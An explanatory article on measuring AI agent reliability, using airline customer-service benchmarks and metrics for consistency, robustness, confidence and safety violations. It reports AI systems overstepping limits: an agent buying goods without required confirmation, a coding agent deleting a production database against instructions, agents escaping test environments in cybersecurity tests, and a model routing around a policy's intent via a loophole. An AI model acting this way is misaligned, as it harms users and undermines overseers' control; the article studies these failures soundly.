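# The Reliability of AI Systems: Its Dimensions, and How Outputs Are Verified as Autonomy Increases

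## What makes an AI system reliable rather than merely accurate?

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does its intended job under stated conditions. Accuracy is a narrower measure, the share of attempts that succeed on a set of test cases. An accurate system can still be unreliable, because accuracy doesn't measure which attempts fail, whether the failures are predictable, or how much harm they cause. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling have worked on reliability in this broader sense for decades, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI.

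One wrong answer can matter more than a system's average accuracy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. In answer to a question about bereavement fares, the site's support chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied for the refund. The airline did not pay it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

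Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The legal test was whether the company had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Rivers found that it had not. The decision contains no figure for how often the chatbot was right. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. Proof of careful testing might have helped the airline, but a high average accuracy alone would not have changed what Moffatt read and paid for. Business Law Today, a publication of the American Bar Association, notes that the ruling is not a court decision, so it carries limited legal weight.

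### An airline agent

The chatbot gave Moffatt information, and Moffatt acted on it. Many newer systems take the action themselves. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search or database command. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a public simulation of customer service at an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written policy and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. Under the policy, anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may always cancel, while economy passengers need travel insurance that covers the reason.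 The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules, so it will cancel an uninsured economy ticket booked last week if the agent asks it to.

Suppose a customer asks for that. The agent should collect the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason, look up the booking, check it against the policy and refuse. The request and the conditions for success make up a task. One attempt at a task is a run, and the sequence of steps and tool calls in it is the run's trajectory. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. The airline part of *τ-bench* has 50 tasks, and its scoring program compares the database at the end of each run with the only correct final state. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

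An agent's success depends on the state of the database, regardless of its closing message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction between an agent's closing statement that "Your flight has been booked" and the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing over a stated length of time, in stated operating conditions, a definition summarised in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Aviation certifiers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The target covers a specific kind of failure and is measured per flight hour. A benchmark score of 90% usually comes without a specified kind of failure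 or a unit of use, and nobody has established that the benchmark's tasks resemble the requests customers will make.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, an operating envelope, and evidence.

Failure is harder to define than it seems. Cancelling the wrong ticket is plainly a failure, but an agent can also reach the right final state in a forbidden way, such as by changing an order before the customer has confirmed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can pass such a run. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure, since their definition covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Under that rule alone, an agent that handed over every case would have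 a perfect record, so the airline must also state how many requests it expects the agent to complete.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. For the airline agent, it might be customers with existing reservations, the current policy document and the thirteen tools in their present form. The evidence consists of tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Once someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the policy, the affected parts need testing again.

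Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the classical definition applies to AI. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it does not yet apply directly to agents, because failure is ambiguous, requests are open-ended and operating conditions drift. They instead measure behaviour along four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Pan and colleagues think the established methods still provide a usable foundation if engineers reinterpret terms such as exposure, which they might count in task-hours or tool calls. Which view fits better depends largely on the system. An airline can count requests and define a wrong cancellation, so a failure rate per thousand requests is meaningful. For a general assistant that browses arbitrary web pages, nobody can list the demands in advance, so the doubts of Rabanser and colleagues look well founded.

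### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. They follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

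In the airline example, the fault could be an ambiguous sentence in the policy, which has no effect until a customer's request involves it. The error is a false statement that then enters the agent's working notes, such as that the ticket is refundable. The failure occurs when the agent tells the customer this or cancels the booking. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, the agent might look up the reservation again, find that the ticket has no insurance, and correct itself before acting. A check made between the error and the failure can still prevent harm.

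A failure in one component can also spread to the components that depend on it. If a booking is wrongly cancelled, for example, the booking system sells the seat to someone else, and the first passenger finds out at the gate. Pan and colleagues describe a similar chain in maintenance work, in which a retrieval tool returns a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed in isolation, so Pan and colleagues assess the whole deployed system, including its data, its tools and the people around it, rather than the model alone.

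Avižienis and colleagues place reliability within a broader property, dependability, which they define as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness to deliver correct service (the airline agent answers when a customer writes);
- reliability, or continuity of correct service (it goes on handling requests correctly);
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
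- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system (nobody's booking changes without authority);
- maintainability, or how well the system can undergo repair and modification.

Researchers studying AI agents use "reliability" more broadly than this list does. Rabanser and colleagues include safety and how well a system signals its own likely failures. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the servers and software around the agent.

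### Verification and validation

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Verification checks for the first problem and validation for the second. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, takes its definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. It defines verification as checking whether the output meets the requirements given to the developers, and validation as checking whether the product meets the needs of its intended use, which requires the evaluator to know who will use it and for what. These definitions are not settled. Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" only for checking the specification itself, and NIST was still inviting comments on how to define both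 terms when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

Reliability and accuracy can diverge, as they did when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the successor to *τ-bench*. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted a different flight. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark scored a refusal as correct. But the policy also allows any passenger to change cabin and passengers in other cabins to change flights, so the model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight. According to Anthropic's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped doing this once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification.

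The run failed verification against the benchmark's expected result. Whether it would pass validation depends on whose needs count. Anthropic judged that the model had found a better solution for the customer, but an airline that sells basic economy tickets cheaply because they can't be changed would probably disagree. In the engineers' terms, the fault was in the policy text, so a test that only compared outputs with that text could have missed it.

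### Two agents with the same score

Two versions of the airline agent could both have 90% accuracy on the same requests. Agent A always fails on trips where the passenger has already flown one leg, which make up a tenth of requests, and handles everything else correctly. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of getting any request wrong, whatever it is about.

The airline can deploy A with a limit. Before A acts, a few lines of ordinary code check whether the passenger has used any part of the ticket and, if so, send the request to staff. A makes no mistakes on the remaining nine tenths of requests. No such rule exists for B. If staff take over any tenth of its requests, B still gets one in ten of the rest wrong, so the airline would have to check everything B does to catch all of its mistakes.

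Testing also works differently for the two. A single test with a partly flown trip exposes A's fault, and an engineer can reproduce it at will. B passes any one test nine times out of ten. If five customers make identical requests, B has about a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of treating all five correctly. Some customers would get a refund and others in the same position would not, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that this can expose a company to legal liability. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that engineers can reproduce "solid" and the rest "elusive", and report that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

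But A's advantage holds only if somebody knows the pattern and the code can detect it before the agent acts. Without the limit, A's accuracy also depends on the mix of requests. If a storm strands passengers halfway and partly flown trips rise to a third of requests, A's accuracy falls to 67%, while B's stays at 90%.

B has one advantage over A, which is that repetition can make it more accurate. If the airline runs B three times on each request and takes the majority result, the chance of a correct result is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%, provided the runs fail independently and none of them changes the real database before the vote. Repetition does not help A, because it gives the same wrong result each time. Even with voting, B gets 28 in every thousand requests wrong, and the airline does not know which ones.

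Real agents fall between A and B, with a success rate that varies from task to task. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make the distinction pointless only if they never failed. Current agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks, so two systems with the same score can still call for quite different precautions.

### When nobody reviews the output

How much B's unpredictability matters depends on its autonomy, the extent to which its outputs take effect without a person's approval. At a thousand requests a day, B produces about a hundred wrong results. If a member of staff reviews every result before it takes effect, the wrong ones are bad drafts that take up the reviewer's time. Without that review, they become wrong cancellations, refunds or refusals that affect passengers. Rabanser and colleagues think programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite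 their flaws because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they write, "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

This assumes that the reviewer notices the bad drafts, which is far from certain. With agents, the timing of the review also matters. A person who reads only the agent's final message to the customer sees it after the tool calls have already changed the database, so an agent can still take its most important actions autonomously even if a person reads every message it sends. To stop a wrong cancellation, a person has to review it before the agent calls the cancellation tool. In Moffatt's case, nobody reviewed the chatbot's answer before Moffatt received it, and the first person to check it against the airline's policy did so after Moffatt had paid.

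## Which dimensions does reliability divide into, and how is each measured?

The two airline agents were both 90% accurate, but one failed only on partly flown trips and the other failed at random. To capture such differences, Rabanser and colleagues measure twelve quantities besides accuracy, grouped under four headings. Consistency is how similar repeated runs of the same task are. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording, tools or environment change but the task doesn't. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety is how rarely an agent breaks set constraints and how little harm results when it does. This narrow, operational definition excludes deliberate attacks and wider questions about an AI system's goals.

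### Engineering roots

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control, and found the same four concerns in each: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, flight-critical software has to behave the same way every time, and the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for computers in reactors. For robustness, aviation authorities test equipment at extreme temperatures and under vibration. For predictability, nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely each one is. Safety rules in all four industries get stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

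Aviation engineers derive their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from an overall accident target. According to an article from the International Federation of Airworthiness, that target is less than one accident per ten million hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition may occur at most once in a billion hours. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a general-purpose agent, because nobody has a full list of the ways it can fail.

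The comparison with engineering is loosest for predictability. Nuclear engineers work out failure probabilities by studying the plant from outside, whereas Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent how confident it is. They argue that most users of commercial models have no other practical option because the standard interfaces don't show a model's internal workings.

The team tested agents on the airline part of *τ-bench* and on GAIA. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Runs still differed because of rounding in parallel calculations and other traffic on the servers. At higher temperatures,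 agents may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

### Consistency of results

In 2024 New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Outcome consistency measures this kind of variation. An agent that passes a task in a share p of its runs scores (2p − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. The formula comes from the variance of pass/fail results, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

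Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. The steady agent passes the same three tasks on every run and always fails the other two. The erratic agent passes each task on three of its five runs. Both succeed in 15 of 25 runs, so both are 60% accurate. For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so its outcome consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6 on every task, so its outcome consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

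This formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, the preprint overestimated the variance by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs the factor is 1.25, so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. An agent that passed a task four times out of five scored 0 on that task, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old formula.

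High outcome consistency can also mean that an agent fails consistently. The least accurate of the tracker's 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds on 79.1%.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistent success called pass^k, which is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of its n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The erratic agent succeeded in three of its five runs, so both runs succeed in three of the ten possible pairs, and its pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring its success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average when the rate comes from only a few runs.

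Pass@k, an older measure with a confusingly similar name, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). It suits programming tasks, where tests can pick out a working solution from several attempts.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass^2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| pass^3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
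| pass^5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| pass@3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The erratic agent gets a perfect score on pass@3, because any three of its runs at a task include a success, but it scores far worse than the steady agent on pass^3. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an airline that answers each customer once, without anyone choosing among several attempts.

Both estimates need runs that don't affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that runs are independent only if earlier ones leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the agent cancels a reservation in the first run, it has a different task in the second, so testers have to restore the database between runs.

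*SEATauBench* (2026), the same kind of test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by accuracy. The steady agent scores 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the erratic agent scores 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds, whereas outcome consistency gives that agent a perfect score.

Rabanser and colleagues want their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency still partly depends on it. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64, even if its errors are completely random, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score zero. A newer model may score higher than an older one just because it makes fewer mistakes, so the fairest comparisons are between agents of similar accuracy.

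### Consistency of paths and costs

An agent can reach the same result in different ways on different runs. For example, an agent that fulfils online orders might check the stock before charging the customer's card on one run, and charge the card first on another. Both runs may succeed, but if the second crashes between those two steps, the customer may have paid for something the shop doesn't have. A process is also harder to audit when the order of its steps varies.

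Two of the twelve metrics cover these differences. One of them, distributional trajectory consistency, compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two sets of frequencies and measures how far each set is from that average. The score is 1 minus the typical divergence. In the example, both runs contain the same four actions, so the score is 1.

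Sequential trajectory consistency compares the order of actions in two runs. It is calculated by taking the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If two runs have the same four actions but two of them are swapped, it takes two edits to match them, so the score is 0.5. The *Methodology* page specifies that both metrics compare only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

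These metrics compare types of action, so they miss differences in the arguments an agent gives a tool, such as the amount of a refund. An agent can get a perfect trajectory score while refunding $50 to one customer and $500 to another with an identical claim. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks and found that agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving them the same arguments.

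Resource consistency measures how much time, money and computation vary between runs. The researchers divide each resource's standard deviation by its mean, average these ratios, and raise e to the negative of that average. If the ratios average 0.5, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The paper gives the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. That agent would be hard to budget for even if it always got the right answer.

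### Robustness to changed conditions

All three robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that drops from 40% to 30%. The score is capped at 1, even if the agent does better after the change.

The test of prompt robustness uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each task's instructions five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, a question asking for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes one that begins "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". This version leaves out the country. The answer is still the population of Paris, but a similar omission could change the answer to another question, and the agent would then look fragile because of GPT-4o's error.

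To measure environment robustness, the researchers give the agent the same information in a different format. In the airline simulation, for example, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the names of database fields and tool parameters change. Software suppliers make such changes without warning, so an agent should still find the right flight despite them.

To measure fault robustness, software intercepts the agent's tool calls and triggers a fault on 20% of them. Most faults are time-outs, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and a few are incomplete, garbled or empty replies. In the published pseudocode, however, the software then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls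 has roughly a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the near-perfect scores of most models are weak evidence that they cope well with failing tools.

The metrics also miss some sensitivity to change because they compare averages. If an agent attempts five tasks and solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 with the original wording but tasks 3, 4 and 5 with the new wording, its prompt robustness is a perfect 1, even though its results differ on four of the five tasks. Comparing the results task by task would reveal this, provided that each version is run several times to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation.

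### Predictability

When an agent finishes a task, the researchers ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the whole conversation still available to it. They compute three metrics from these ratings.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. To measure it, the researchers sort tasks into ten bands by confidence and, in each band, find the gap between average confidence and the share of tasks that succeeded. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtract the result from 1.

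Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The third metric comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, the metric is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

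Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One always states 70% confidence, while the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated because its 70% confidence matches its 70% success rate. But its discrimination is 0.5, since every pair is a tie. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, so its Brier-based score is 0.79.

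The varying agent has perfect discrimination but worse calibration than the constant agent. It is always right when its confidence is 95%, a gap of 5 points, and always wrong when its confidence is 30%, a gap of 30 points. These gaps give it a calibration score of 0.875. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3², or about 0.03, so its Brier-based score is about 0.97. An airline could use the varying agent's confidence to decide which cases to pass to staff, but not the constant agent's, because that is the same for every case.

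The Brier-based score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.95, although its stated confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. An agent that always stated 50% would score 0.75 whatever its accuracy, so a score such as 0.7 can look better than it is. Nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score below 0.75.

### Operational safety

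Constraints are rules that apply to every task, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. GPT-4o checks a record of each run for violations and rates their severity. In the airline tasks, the constraints include protecting other customers' data, charging and refunding the right amounts, and changing bookings only when the customer has asked.

The first safety metric, compliance, is the share of tasks in which the agent violates no constraint. An agent that skips the identity check because a caller gives the booking number violates a constraint, even if the caller turns out to be the account holder, since someone who guessed the number could get through the same way. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent committed a similar violation when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required.

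The second metric, harm severity, covers only tasks with violations. The worst violation in each task gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The metric is 1 minus the average weight, so despite its name, a higher score means less harm. Rabanser and colleagues connect it with a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

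The overall safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Suppose one airline agent commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 1% of runs, while another commits a minor one (severity 0.25) in 4%. Their scores are 1 − 0.01 × 1 and 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which both equal 0.99. At a thousand requests a day, the first agent would commit about ten severe violations daily and the second about forty minor ones.

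Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide severe incidents. If an agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, adding a safety score of 0.99 would raise its average to about 0.85, even if it caused ten severe incidents a day. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for poor safety.

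Multiplying likelihood by severity discards information. Rabanser and colleagues trace this method to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), but that paper defines risk as a "set of triplets", each a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The full set would keep severe incidents separate from small ones. The weights also make the worst possible event only four times as bad as a minor slip. Pan and colleagues use the same multiplication, and note that agents tend to have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An average summarizes that pattern poorly.

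The severity ratings also depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. GPT-4o's instructions class the exposure of personal data as high severity, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10. But when the researchers convert points into weights, they count anything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, which halves the weight. A public review of the preprint on PREreview also points out that nobody has established how reliably GPT-4o judges harm.

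### Recovery, governance and sound reasoning

The four dimensions do not cover what happens after a failure. Pan and colleagues keep all four and add recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

Recoverability is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and the share of attempts to reverse it that succeed. If a system wrongly cancels a flight booking, for example, the airline could measure how soon staff notice and check whether they can restore the passenger's seat. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. One test is whether a company can trace where an agent's stored information came from and delete it when the law requires.

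Both properties depend heavily on logs, permissions and reversible transactions, which are part of the software around the model. Pan and colleagues offer mainly questions and possible measures for both, but no standard test that a buyer could use to compare two agents.

Pan and colleagues require sound reasoning as well as right answers. The steps that lead to a conclusion should follow from the available information, rest on checked sources, cover the constraints of the task and agree across repeated runs. Suppose the airline agent refuses to cancel an uninsured ticket because it misreads the travel date and concludes that the flight has left. The refusal is correct and the database stays as it should, so *τ-bench* would record a success, but Pan and colleagues would record a failure because the reasoning was wrong. The stricter rule matters in practice because the same misreading could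 lead the agent to refuse a passenger who does have insurance.

Checking reasoning is much harder than checking a database. A person or another program has to compare each step with earlier facts or tool call results. After answering, a model can also produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating a convincing explanation as proof.

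To diagnose failures, they sort them into four levels:

- Level 1 is a failure of a technical component, such as a wrong prediction or an outdated document from a search tool. Pan and colleagues put the false answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt here.
- Level 2 is a failure of the agent's operating loop. Each output may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or retries without limit.
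- Level 3 is a failure of conduct, in which the agent's actions break rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy or oversight. Cancelling a booking before the customer confirms would be one.
- Level 4 is a failure of the network of agents or its governance. For example, two agents built on the same model might both approve the same wrong refund, so the second adds little protection.

The levels help engineers choose a repair. An outdated document calls for better source checking, while an agent that exceeds its authority needs tighter permissions. A single incident can involve failures at several levels, so a company that adds up its incidents by level will count some more than once. Pan and colleagues find failures at all four levels in cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. The agents found a way out, continued past the boundary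 and acted without authorisation, while the people running the tests had weak oversight of the environment.

### How much is a matter of choice

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The consistency score gives equal weight to the consistency of results, paths and costs. For predictability, they use only the Brier-based metric, because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

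Other weights would change the rankings. Two agents on the tracker have the same overall score of 0.76. The first scores 0.76 for consistency, 0.59 for predictability and 0.93 for robustness, and the second scores 0.70, 0.74 and 0.85. If predictability counted for half the total, the second would lead by 0.76 to 0.72. If consistency counted for half, the first would lead slightly. The PREreview assessment criticises the lack of guidance on choosing weights. It also warns that the average may count the same property twice if metrics rise and fall together. This is likely for outcome consistency and the Brier-based score, since higher accuracy tends to raise both.

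In *New Paper*, an essay about the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their dimensions and metrics are partly subjective. They fixed the metrics before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that showed slow progress. This protects against biased selection, but it doesn't make equal weights right for an airline or a hospital. In their paper, they advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application, which seems the better use of the scheme.

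Some dimensions of reliability are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be highly consistent but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection and answer that users can reweight or omit a metric.

An agent that takes the same path on every run is easier to audit, but one that can try another route may cope better when something blocks its usual one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the different action sequences four models used on repeated runs of the same task. The models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks with one or two sequences, and 41–65% on tasks with four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard tasks produce both more variation and more errors. Among easy tasks alone, accuracy was 16.5 percentage points higher with consistent paths for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.8 points higher for GPT-5, but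 almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Varied paths can be a warning sign, but the study doesn't establish that forcing an agent to repeat the same steps would make it more accurate.

In many jobs, only some steps need to follow a fixed order. The airline agent should always check a customer's identity before it opens the account and always get confirmation before it cancels a booking, but it hardly matters whether it looks up the fare rules or the flight times first. The sequential trajectory metric weights every change of order equally, so an airline would do better to test the required steps separately.

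## How reliable are current agents on these dimensions?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested 15 models on GAIA and the airline tasks: six from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5), five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7) and four Gemini models from Google. They didn't test later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers have since run those models repeatedly on different tasks, and some of their results suggest a different conclusion.

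### Consistency

Princeton University's tracker averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and a single model's score can differ greatly between benchmarks. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the site that hosts the tracker, GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 on the airline tasks (*GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) but only 0.60 on GAIA (*Benchmark*). Since a task with mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04, GPT-5.5's results must have varied on roughly 40–60% of the GAIA questions.

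Agents tend to choose similar actions on each run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for consistency in the types of action it uses and 0.61 for consistency in their order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning. But some of the gap comes from the metrics, because a change in the mix of actions lowers both scores, while a change of order lowers only the order score.

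Agents' resource use also varies. GPT-5.5's resource consistency on GAIA is 0.61, which means the standard deviation of its resource use is typically about half the mean. Most models' resource use becomes harder to predict as the questions get harder.

Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Flash an outcome consistency of 0.73 on the airline tasks, against 0.66 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two are level on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But some small models are consistent because they consistently fail. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.76 for consistency on the airline tasks but succeeds on only 20.5% of runs, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

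### Robustness

Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for fault robustness, although the automatic retries in the test software may explain much of that. Most also perform well when data formats change.

Rephrased instructions cause more trouble, especially on GAIA, where scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scores 0.77, so it loses nearly a quarter of its accuracy when the questions are written in a hurried style. Rabanser and colleagues think rephrasing does less harm on the airline tasks because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the misunderstanding grows from there.

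Newer models do better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.88 on rephrased GAIA questions, up from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 scores 0.91 on GAIA and a perfect 1.00 on the airline tasks.

### Confidence

Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but they haven't consistently improved at identifying which tasks they got wrong. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the airline tasks, the newer model's discrimination is 0.52, so its confidence ranks successes above failures hardly better than chance.

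Most models are overconfident on GAIA, but Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that declining low-confidence cases helped only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and only modestly. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72 on those tasks suggests that its confidence is also somewhat useful.

### Safety violations

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one constraint in 64% of airline tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models.

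Severe violations are rare, but perhaps not rare enough for an airline. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 means that its violations have an average weight of 0.6. The possible weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with 1 for severe violations, so between a fifth and just under half of the tasks with a violation must have involved a severe one. That is 1–3% of all tasks, or 13 to 30 a day for an agent that handles a thousand requests daily. The estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of cases that GPT-4o rated.

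### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Across the tracker's agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because of the metrics themselves. Fault robustness, for example, is so close to its maximum that it can barely rise. Measuring how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removes is therefore more informative.

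The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, using Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for the older model.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

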